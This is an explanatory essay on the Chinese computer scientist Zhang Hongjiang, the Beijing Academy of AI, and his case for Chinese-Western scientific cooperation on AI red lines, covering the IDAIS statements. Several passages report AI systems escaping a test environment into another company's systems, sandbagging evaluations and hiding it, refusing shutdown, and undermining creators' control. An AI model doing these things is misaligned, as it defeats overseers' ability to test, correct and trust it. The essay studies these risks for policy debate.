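# Zhang Hongjiang's case for scientific cooperation between China and the West on AI risk

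## Who Zhang Hongjiang is and why both sides listen to him

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) is a Chinese computer scientist, a former technology executive and the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute that opened in 2018. He argues that advanced AI could endanger all of humanity, and that scientists in China and the West should therefore work together to make it safe even while their governments compete. His best-known statement of this argument is a June 2024 interview with the *Financial Times*.

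Other scientists in China and the West hold similar views, but Zhang has an advantage in making the case, which comes mostly from his career. He spent about twenty years with Singaporean and American research organisations, then ran a Chinese software company, and then chaired an institute backed by the Beijing city government.

### Career

Zhang earned a bachelor's degree at Zhengzhou University in central China in 1982 and a doctorate in electrical engineering at the Technical University of Denmark in 1991. He worked at the Institute of Systems Science at the National University of Singapore and was a research manager at HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm, in Palo Alto, California. His field was multimedia computing. People had long relied on typed captions to find pictures and film clips, and Zhang worked on methods for analysing the images themselves, so that people could search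 and browse them by what they show.

He returned to China with Microsoft as a founding member of Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, and became its assistant managing director. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's biography, *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), he also ran Microsoft's Advanced Technology Center and was chief technology officer of its Asia-Pacific research and development group.

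In 2011 he left to become chief executive of Kingsoft, a Chinese software and internet company listed in Hong Kong. He also founded and led its cloud computing business. He retired on 1 December 2016. Kingsoft told shareholders that his term had expired, that he had no disagreement with the board and that he would stay on as a consultant. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, records in *Hongjiang Zhang* that he later headed a technical strategy research centre at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

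In February 2022 the US National Academy of Engineering elected Zhang an international member, one of the highest honours in American engineering. The academy chose him for "outstanding technical contributions and leadership in the field of multimedia computing", according to Tsinghua AIR's *Congratulations! Prof. ZHANG Hongjiang was Elected as an International Member* (2022). He is also a fellow of the ACM and the IEEE, the two main international societies for computing and electrical engineering. These honours give other scientists reason to take him seriously, but they are for work on pictures and video, not AI safety. His warnings about catastrophe draw more on his long experience in AI than on safety research of his own.

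He also has a commercial interest in Chinese AI. In 2023, SCAI listed him as a venture partner at the investment firm Source Code Capital and a senior adviser to the private equity group Carlyle. SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2025) named him as co-founder and chairman of WIZ.AI.

### BAAI, and Zhang's posts there

BAAI is a non-profit, but it is not independent of government. Beijing's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian, the district where the city's main universities are, launched it in November 2018. In *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, written for Peking University's news service, Deng (2018) reported that China's science minister and Beijing's mayor attended the ceremony and that Huang, a computer scientist at the university, became the first dean. Deng wrote that the institute was under the "direction and support" of the city and district governments.

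Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii supported the institute as partners, according to *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI. BAAI describes itself as a "collaborative hub" for long-term research on the fundamentals of AI. Huang told the *Beijing News* in 2025 that the institute should do what universities can't do and companies are reluctant to do, according to a summary of the interview in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025).

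Much of BAAI's early work was finding and paying people. In 2019 it planned to fund 300 AI scholars, chosen over three years, at about $71,000 a year. Admirers have compared BAAI to the Whampoa Academy, the military school that trained many of republican China's commanders. The institute also built Wudao, one of China's first large language models, which are systems that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it.

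How much BAAI itself contributes to the science is debatable, and Ding was doubtful in 2019. Huang had presented a large image dataset as the institute's achievement, but Ding pointed out that the paper introducing it was Megvii's and listed BAAI among several funders in the acknowledgements. His "cynical take" was that the institute mainly let bureaucrats believe they were doing impressive AI work. Three years after the launch, the Beijing Municipal Government credited BAAI with assisting in more than 1,470 papers. That count does little to show what the institute itself contributed, and Wudao is better evidence.

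Ding exempted BAAI's work on ethics and safety from this criticism. In May 2019 the institute had issued the Beijing AI Principles, a set of ethical guidelines for AI research and use. But Logogram's more recent essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, published in a newsletter on Chinese AI, judged that BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research", although Huang had talked of investing as much in responding to risks as in development. So the institute's influence on this issue comes from its connections and the people it can bring together.

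Zhang's biographies disagree about his position at BAAI. In December 2021 Tsinghua AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University, introduced him as "Chairman of BAAI" in *ZHANG Hongjiang joined AIR as Distinguished Visiting Professor* (2021). Two years later SCAI's biography used the same title in its heading, but its text called him chairman of BAAI's academic advisory committee, a different job. The clearest wording comes from March 2024, when the organisers of an official Chinese policy forum listed him as founder and founding chairman of BAAI's council (创始人、创始理事长) in a seminar summary, China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024). Two months later the organisers of a technology event in Singapore used the past tense, writing in Informa's *Dr Zhang Hongjiang* that he "was" the founding chairman.

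Most likely, Zhang was the council's first chairman, still held that post at the end of 2021, led the advisory committee for a time around 2023, and had given up the chair by the spring of 2024. Huang, who began as dean, is now chairman. Zhang founded BAAI only in the sense that he chaired it from the beginning. Public authorities created it, and Deng's report of the launch doesn't mention him.

### The conference

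BAAI has held a large conference nearly every year since 2019. The first drew 1,500 people, including more than a hundred leading experts from China, the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the Netherlands. A vice minister of science and a vice mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening, and both spoke again in June 2020, when the pandemic had moved the event online. About 150,000 people watched that year, according to *2020 BAAI Conference opens online* (2020), by the Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government. Foreign scientists who spoke at the conference were therefore also addressing Chinese officials from the start.

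The safety of very advanced AI came onto the programme early. Zhang and Huang both endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, a book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that a highly capable machine with a fixed goal is dangerous if its designers have specified the goal even slightly wrong. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have reason to defer to people and accept correction. In a public conversation, probably at the 2021 conference, Zhang and Russell discussed the book and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

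Huang was writing on the same subject at the time. In 2021, he and six other researchers published a paper on technical countermeasures to the risks of AGI, one of the first substantial Chinese treatments of the subject. They traced the danger to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and what they called "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram found the paper muddled in places. For instance, the researchers recommend evolutionary algorithms as a way to give machines human values, then call the same thing extremely difficult a paragraph later. Still, the leaders of a state-backed Chinese laboratory were discussing these risks in public more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

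The June 2023 conference got far more attention abroad. On 10 June it included a full day on AI safety and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and from Berkeley, Tsinghua and Peking University. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and takes no government money, co-hosted the day and described it in *AI Safety in China #1*.

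Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video link and asked Chinese researchers to help with technical work on alignment. He told the audience that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", according to a Bloomberg report that Caixin ran as *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern neural networks, explained why superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) might arrive sooner than he used to think, and why people would find it hard to control. Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, discussed how to get international cooperation before an arms race over AGI began. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, also spoke. That spring, his institute had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more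 powerful than GPT-4, and Huang had signed it.

It would be easy to make too much of this. Altman was on a goodwill tour of Asia, and a video speech commits nobody to anything. Concordia AI, as co-host, had every reason to present the day as a success, and its account doesn't say who persuaded the foreign speakers to take part, so Zhang's personal share in it is uncertain. But some of the contacts did lead on to something. Four months later Russell and Yao were among the conveners of the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), at Ditchley Park in England, where Chinese and Western scientists agreed a joint statement, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) recorded. (Another of the conveners, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, is a different person from Zhang Hongjiang.)

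The conference has also continued after Zhang's chairmanship ended. Two Turing Award winners spoke at the opening of the eighth conference in June 2026, including the American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, who talked about AI and security (Liu, 2026, *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*).

A Western listener might still wonder whether scientists this close to the Chinese state mean what they say about AI risk. Logogram's essay on Huang and two other senior scientists argues that prominent Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party's line and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but have a good deal of freedom where the leadership has not yet settled its view. This fits Zhang's situation too. The essay also notes that most of the statements it collects were made in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and were not promoted abroad, which suggests they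 were not meant to deceive foreigners. That is a fair point about Huang, but it helps less with Zhang's interview in the *Financial Times*, which was in English for foreign readers.

### Terms

People who study diplomacy classify international talks by who takes part, and *Track I* means official talks between governments. When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to set up a Track I dialogue on AI, their governments' first direct engagement on AI safety in two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Later that year, a veteran American diplomat wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that there were still few details and that trust was low on both sides.

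IDAIS is a *Track II* dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between scientists, scholars or former officials, who speak for themselves and cannot bind their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security studies centre at Tsinghua have run another, on AI and national security, since October 2019. The head of its American delegation said at a public event that it had held eleven rounds by January 2025 (Brookings Institution, 2025).

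An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Concern about such risks from AI extends beyond California. Zeng Yi, an adviser to China's science ministry, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries "a risk of causing human extinction". *Loss of control* is a narrower term for a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. China's ambassador to the UN raised this worry at the same meeting, saying that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

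A *red line* is something that an AI system must never do or be able to do, whoever builds it. Russell argued at a forum in Hong Kong that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what "safe" means, but that people can write down some things they definitely don't want a system to do (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*). This approach is attractive for two countries that distrust each other, because they can agree on a short list of prohibitions without first agreeing on what good AI would look like.

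*Export controls* here are US rules that restrict Chinese users from buying or accessing advanced chips, which supply most of the processing power needed to train and run large AI models. The controls matter to safety talks because many people in China see the two as connected. The diplomat writing in ChinaTalk, for example, mentions a recent commentary in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

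## The argument, step by step, in his own statements

Zhang made most of his public case in 2024. On 24 March he spoke in Chinese at the China Development Forum, a state conference in Beijing, and the organisers published a summary in the third person. That month he also sat on a panel with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the Chinese government, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, published the discussion in English in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024). The Financial Times published its interview with Zhang, *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024), on 27 June.

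Zhang's fullest later statement is an interview with Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, at a forum in Singapore on 24 September 2026. Yicai Global published it in English as *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), and Yicai's Chinese edition published a longer version. The speech summary is a paraphrase and the panel translation was done largely by machine, so both are better evidence of Zhang's ideas than of his exact words.

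Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems become more capable as developers make them larger, and they keep getting cheaper to train and run.
2. Machines may soon learn faster than people.
3. A system that can improve itself could escape human control.
4. The result could be a catastrophe for everyone, up to human extinction.
5. So the world needs red lines, techniques that stop AI systems from crossing them, and better governance. These require scientists and policymakers to cooperate across borders.

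### Bigger and cheaper models

Zhang starts from the scaling law, the observation that AI models improve in a fairly regular way as developers give them more parameters, data and computing power. In the speech, he said language models trained on a few billion units of data could solve only some language-processing problems, while those trained on more than 500 billion could solve practically all of them.

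On the panel he was blunter. The moderator brought up Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who doubts that training on huge amounts of text can produce human-level intelligence. Zhang answered that people who expect this approach to hit its limits soon "are actually not real practitioners". This doesn't answer their objection, and it is an odd thing to say about LeCun, who helped create the field. But Zhang's prediction has held up well. At a Shanghai conference in September 2025, he said that the scaling law still held and that reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer, had opened a second curve (Li, 2025, *2025外滩大会*). A year later he pointed out that a general-purpose model with no special training had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he found frightening.

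Zhang also gave figures for cost in the speech, and called them a new Moore's law, after the old rule of thumb about how fast computer chips improve. He said that models advance by a generation every one to two years, that the cost of training falls to a quarter every 18 months, and that the cost of inference, or running a trained model, falls to a tenth every four months. At those rates, training would cost 1/16 as much after three years, and inference would cost 1/1,000 as much after one year.

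Zhang used the figures to explain why large models would spread. He did not say in the speech what they would mean for a country that tried to hold back on its own, but this can be worked out. Suppose a government stops its companies from training a dangerous model that would cost $1 billion. At Zhang's rate, the same model would cost $250 million after 18 months and $62.5 million after three years. A developer elsewhere with a tenth of the original budget could afford it after about 30 months, and one with a hundredth of the budget after about five years. The government would have delayed the model, but somebody else would then build it. Once it existed, the fall in inference costs would make it cheap to run many copies.

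The China Development Research Foundation summary gives no source for these numbers, and a thousandfold fall every year is very steep. The numbers also make sense only for a model of fixed ability. Spending on the newest models has been rising, and Zhang himself said in 2025 that the big American technology companies would put more than $300 billion into AI that year. So a leading country that held back could still slow progress at the frontier, but it couldn't stop others from getting models as capable as earlier frontier ones.

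The calculation also weakens Zhang's own case somewhat, because if falling costs defeat restraint by one country, they will eventually defeat joint restraint by two. China and the United States have the leading developers, so together they could delay a model for longer than either could alone, but smaller countries and companies would one day be able to afford to build it. Given his figures, safety techniques that anyone can adopt look more useful than a two-country agreement not to build something.

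### Faster learners and loss of control

The speech relied on Geoffrey Hinton for the claim that digital systems can learn from one another and pass on what they have accumulated to the next system. Zhang described human learning as a nearly flat line and machine learning as an exponential curve, and said that once they cross, people can't catch up. New machines would then do even the new jobs that replace the old ones. In December 2025, he also said that superintelligence could make the current AI revolution the first major technological revolution to reduce the number of human jobs, according to TMTPost's *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (2025).

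The two lines illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it. An exponential curve always overtakes a gentle slope if it continues long enough, and whether this one will continue is in dispute. On the panel, Zhang gave a more concrete example from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the chess champion Garry Kasparov expected machines to be a great help to human players. Today chess programs don't need human help. Chess is only one game, but it shows how short the period of useful partnership between humans and machines can be.

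In the speech, Zhang said that a system able to improve itself would be more frightening than unemployment and would bring, in the summary's words, deep-seated risks for humanity. The summary gives no reason, but presumably a system that keeps redesigning itself could change faster than people can test and correct it.

In the 2026 interview, Zhang described three ways a model could do harm: bad people may misuse it, its designers may have had bad intentions, or it may cause unexpected damage while carrying out a task nobody meant to be harmful. He worries most about the last, because the model "has the ability to design its own behaviors without realizing the risks involved".

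In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one had broken out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) reported the incident for Chinese readers in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*. Zhang said the incident mattered, however much damage it did, because the designers had meant no harm. He also said AI may already have crossed some red lines.

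This is good evidence for part of his argument, that a model can do something its makers would have forbidden, to a company that had no part in the test, just because it is pursuing a task. It is not evidence of runaway self-improvement, and getting out of a test environment is a long way from becoming impossible to stop. Zhang doesn't put a probability on that outcome in the speech, on the panel or in the Yicai interview, so it is hard to tell how likely he thinks it is.

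He also spends little time on the claim that the harm would cross borders. He doesn't need to for extinction, but governments could deal with many lesser harms, such as unemployment, mostly at home, so his case for cooperation depends heavily on the worst outcomes. Cyberattacks are somewhere in between. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, but a model that can break into one company over the internet can do the same to a company abroad.

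### Red lines, and how to hold them

Zhang ended the speech by saying that countries should draw red lines and improve governance, and that researchers should develop more techniques to keep AI from crossing those lines. He said the most important condition was cooperation on safety between the international scientific and policy communities.

Three months later, he named his own red lines to the Financial Times, saying that AI systems should never be able to deceive people, out-persuade them, produce weapons of mass destruction or improve themselves without control. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes a similar joint statement that he and other scientists had agreed in Beijing that March. His own list adds persuasion and leaves out two of the joint statement's five headings, power-seeking and cyberattacks.

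The list is easy to understand but would be hard to apply. Zhang's wording rules out abilities as well as actions. A model that can write a convincing detective story can mislead a reader, so someone would have to decide which kinds of deception count. A ban on models that persuade better than people would need an agreed test comparing them with human persuaders. Developers may already have crossed the line on deception. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published by China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, cites industry reports of models that noticed they were being evaluated, deliberately performed worse and disguised what they had done.

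To enforce the lines, Zhang proposed on the panel that every AI model should have to pass a safety certification before release. He also wanted more money for research. He had once heard at a closed meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power plant equipment goes to safety. He asked whether AI developers shouldn't then spend 10% or 15%, given that the technology "may also lead to human extinction". In 2026 he said that a Berkeley professor had raised the question about nuclear spending at the first IDAIS meeting. The 95% figure is hearsay, although Zhang said he believed it, and the comparison works well enough with a lower number. But it is an argument for spending more, which any country or company could do without anyone else's agreement.

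By 2026 he was going further, telling Yicai that the world couldn't rely on individual countries or institutions to restrain themselves and needed mechanisms for cross-border coordination and supervision. He then explained why these would be difficult to build. Nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that inspectors can check with satellites and seismic monitors, but an AI model is software. Advanced models also come from many companies under commercial pressure to move fast, whereas only a few state institutions carry out nuclear tests. Zhang didn't say how supervisors could get around these serious obstacles.

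His view of open models has also become more cautious. In March 2024 he said open-source models were easier to verify and review. In September 2026 he warned that models with openly available weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because they are easy to modify. Both statements can be true, but the warning is awkward for China, whose companies release many of the leading open models.

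Zhang does not argue here for stopping AI development. In the same interview Zhang, who was still an investment partner at Source Code Capital, said that he saw no bubble in AI infrastructure and compared the new data centres to the railways of the 19th century. He wants developers to put more of their effort into testing and less into pushing the frontier. But he also says that computing power drives the frontier forward, so it's not obvious that the world can have both the full build-out and the caution he wants.

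### Is the risk really shared?

The argument assumes that China and the West fear the same thing. One reason to doubt this is that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. Zhang talked to Yicai about extinction and escaped models, and the English headline described his remarks as a call for "AI security". TC260 uses the same Chinese word in the title of its framework and translates it as "safety".

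Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, argued in 2025 that the difference is more than linguistic. He looked at standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued that March. They list 31 main risks for AI developers to guard against, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

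Colville also noted that ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to these standards. When he asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two gave only a stock answer about the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. So when a Western scientist hears China promise "AI safety", that promise may include censorship.

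Sheehan (2024) was more hopeful in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*. He argued that Beijing had made AI safety concerns a higher priority, and according to Colville, he found that Chinese policy documents had begun to use the term "AI safety" for existential risks too. Sheehan added that these concerns remained tied to geopolitical competition.

The 2026 framework partly supports both of them. It calls for AI to remain under human control at all times and warns that self-improving systems might develop faster than people can predict or manage. One of its boxes describes models that refused to shut down and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also lists foreign export controls as an *anquan* risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software, and calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). These positions are compatible,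 since a government can sincerely fear loss of control and still rank it below other concerns.

It is also unclear what Beijing does in practice. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic were warning about. But when reports suggested that China might restrict access to its open models, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments hosted by Stanford, could not tell whether the motive was worry about misaligned AI or about losing know-how to foreigners.

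Zhang is less exposed to this problem than the government is, because he describes the dangers directly. Nobody is likely to confuse extinction or uncontrolled self-improvement with political censorship. He has also said these things in Chinese. The panel is better evidence of this than the March 2024 speech, because the organisers of the speech's forum describe it as a place for dialogue with the world and for showing foreigners that China is open. A Chinese science publication hosted the panel, the people who asked questions were graduates working in China, and Zhang still brought up extinction when he asked for more safety funding. In 2026 he told a Chinese outlet that national interests should give way before risks to human survival, adding that this was his own view. So Logogram's point about Huang's statements in Chinese applies to Zhang too.

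But the dispute over the word matters for his proposals. According to Colville, companies must already file any model they launch in China with the internet regulator and meet its standards. If Zhang's safety certification went through the same office, it could easily end up testing for political obedience as well as safety. That is another reason to prefer a short list of red lines.

Americans don't all share the fear either. Yicai's reporter reminded Zhang that President Trump had repeatedly called slowing down AI a hoax. Zhang replied that it was normal for politicians, researchers and executives to disagree.

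### Would talks among scientists help?

Even if the risk is shared and only cooperation can prevent a catastrophe, meetings of scientists may not produce the kind of cooperation required. An essay from CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, describes experts who identify shared risks at one conference after another, sign declarations and "then watch the world return to fierce competition".

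Zhang told Yicai that if one country stops, another will catch up. He takes this as a reason to coordinate, but it is also the usual reason governments give for not slowing down. Each side would be better off if both held back, but each is afraid of being the only one to do it. Zhang calls zero-sum thinking short-sighted, and he may well be right, but even a far-sighted government would want to know whether its rival was keeping the bargain, and scientists can't promise that on behalf of their governments.

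They can do narrower things, such as working out what a red line means in practice, designing tests for it, and sharing methods that make models easier to control. Another text from Tsinghua CISS suggests a further reason to keep channels open during a period of rivalry: as AI systems become more autonomous, governments may mistake a technical failure for a hostile act. The Hugging Face intrusion shows how this might happen. If an American model had broken into a Chinese company in the same way, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether it was an accident. Scientists who already knew and trusted one another might help explain it, although the governments would also need their own channel.

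### Export controls

Zhang does not appear to have tied American chip controls to the safety dialogue, for instance by making their removal a condition of cooperation. When an audience member raised the chip ban at the March 2024 panel, the other two panellists answered. Li called the shortage of computing power a relatively short-term problem, and Xue doubted that the state could pool the country's chips. Zhang spoke only about talent. According to the summary in Eulerpool's *Zhang Hongjiang* (2024), he did discuss the controls in the Financial Times interview, but in relation to computing power and the long-term development of Chinese AI. The 2026 Yicai interview doesn't mention them.

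The record is thin, so this silence shouldn't carry too much weight. Reports of his appearances in 2025 are mainly about scaling, data centres and jobs, and he may have said more in private. But the silence leaves a gap in his argument. If capability grows with computing power, limits on chips also limit capability, and an American official could use Zhang's own premises to defend them as a safety measure. A Chinese official could answer that slowing only one side is just a way for the other to win. Zhang has not said publicly which of them he thinks is right.

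## How unofficial talks between scientists work, and what they have produced

Zhang has pursued his case in speeches and interviews and through the IDAIS meetings, which he doesn't run. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists the conveners of the first meeting, in October 2023, as Russell, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal. Zhang Hongjiang took part and signed its statement, and BAAI co-hosted the second meeting in Beijing in March 2024.

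### How a meeting works

The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, hosts the series. In 2024 it was a project of FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, but its page doesn't list its donors.

Recent meetings have also had local partners: BAAI in Beijing, the Berggruen Institute (a think tank) in Venice, and two research institutes in Shanghai. The partner probably matters a great deal in China, since a foreign non-profit would struggle on its own to get senior officials to attend.

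Most of the participants are computer scientists and scholars of governance, with some company executives and former officials. A few work in or close to government. One signatory of the Venice statement was an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator, and another ran Singapore's AI safety institute.

In Beijing, the participants spent the first day discussing technical and governance questions and agreed on a statement, which they presented to Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day. The later meetings in Venice and Shanghai followed much the same order. This arrangement suits both groups because the scientists can write things that no ministry has approved, and the officials can listen without committing themselves.

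The organisers publish the statement and the names of its signatories, but not who argued for what or what the group cut. In 2026, when Zhang retold the question about nuclear safety spending, he described the person who had raised it only as a Berkeley professor. This privacy lets people depart from their government's or employer's position. It also means outsiders know the meetings mainly from the organisers' accounts, which are naturally favourable.

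Requiring consensus also tends to make statements less specific. Everyone who signs has to accept the whole text, so the easiest way to settle a disagreement is to write something more general. Futurism, a technology news site, found the Venice statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about.

### The Cold War precedent

The usual model for such talks is the Pugwash conferences. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. They kept meeting for decades and took technical ideas about arms control back to their governments. In 1995 the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped found them. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents IDAIS as a similarly urgent exchange between rivals, although Noema is not a neutral source, since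 the Berggruen Institute publishes it.

The comparison fails in one important way, because AI scientists still have to persuade governments that the worst danger is real. By 1957 everyone knew what a nuclear bomb did to a city, so the Pugwash scientists could concentrate on controlling it. James Lewis, an American policy expert who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings event in October 2026 that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI. He said the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

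### Beijing, March 2024

The second IDAIS met on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. Concordia AI counted 24 signatories in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, while the organisers' page now marks 25. Thirteen of the 25 worked at Chinese institutions or companies. They included Zhang, Huang, BAAI's director Wang Zhongyuan, Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were among the others.

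The head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement. Nobody signed it from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, the American companies that were then building the most advanced models. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, signed the Venice statement six months later.

The signatories set out five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

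- **Replication and improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power-seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
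- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The joint list is more careful than the one Zhang gave the Financial Times three months later. Its rule on deception covers only misleading designers and regulators about the other four dangers, so a model that writes a convincing detective story doesn't break it. The rule on power-seeking is weaker, because people could argue about what "unduly" means.

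To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would bear the burden of proving that their systems would not cross a line. Countries would align their rules, and access to global markets would depend on an international audit of those rules. The scientists also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang signed the statement, but he suggested 10% or 15% on the panel the same month, so his signature does not show that he would choose a third himself.

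The proposal to use market access is the boldest of these measures, because it would give countries a reason other than goodwill to comply. But an audit would have little force unless China and the United States, the two largest markets, both accepted it, and the scientists couldn't arrange that themselves.

The Financial Times reported the meeting in *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* and took the presence of Chinese officials as a sign of tacit endorsement. The organisers wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the officials, whom they didn't name, "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". A host can easily express enthusiasm, and no official agreed to model registration or auditing rules. But the officials' response does show that the Chinese scientists were not acting without their government's knowledge.

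### The other meetings

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park on 31 October 2023, the day before governments gathered at Bletchley Park for Britain's AI Safety Summit. (Noema confuses the two places.) The scientists agreed in general terms that countries needed to coordinate research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists focused on how to enforce the Beijing lines, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes that developers demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. An international body would coordinate the national authorities and could later set standards for checking that each country applied the rules. The scientists also wanted plans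 for reporting incidents and handling emergencies, and more research on verification. These proposals were useful because they began to answer the question Zhang left open in 2026, of how anyone could supervise software across borders, although the answer was mostly a request for more research.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about deception. The signatories wrote that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations before and after release, red lines with a way for others to verify compliance, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Sixteen months earlier, many of the same people had said that no system should be able to consistently deceive its designers. The Shanghai signatories came close to saying that developers had crossed that line, and no penalty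 followed. The scientists met again in London in April 2026.

Zhang signed the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice statements, but it is unclear whether he signed the Shanghai one. The organisers' list of people marks only Fu Ying as a Shanghai signatory, even though Hinton, Yao and Russell all took part, so the lack of a mark beside Zhang's name is only weak evidence that he did not sign.

### Talks without trust

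The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has a narrower subject, AI in national security, and its organisers say it rests on mutual interest, not trust. Neither side wants a war to start because a machine made a mistake or an officer misread what a machine did, and that is reason enough to talk even if they don't agree that AI might wipe out humanity.

IDAIS depends more on shared conviction. Most participants already believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which makes it easier for them to agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence of what their governments would accept. The Brookings approach looks sturdier in bad times, since it lasted through the pandemic and a change of American president. But it relies on mutual interest, so it can support cooperation only where the two sides' interests overlap, and it gives neither side much reason to slow down its own research.

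The two efforts share some people. Fu Ying, for example, signed the Beijing and Venice statements and founded the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. Such overlap may be one way for ideas to pass between the scientists and the security experts.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official talks have been much less regular. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. They produced no joint statement, and no second round followed under President Biden. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and had no means of verification, but in it both presidents endorsed a specific limit.

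In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Economic officials discussed AI in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on the subject.

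The ministry claimed only that the September session was the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held their first AI dialogue in Geneva. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, avoided the confusion by calling the talks "renewed".

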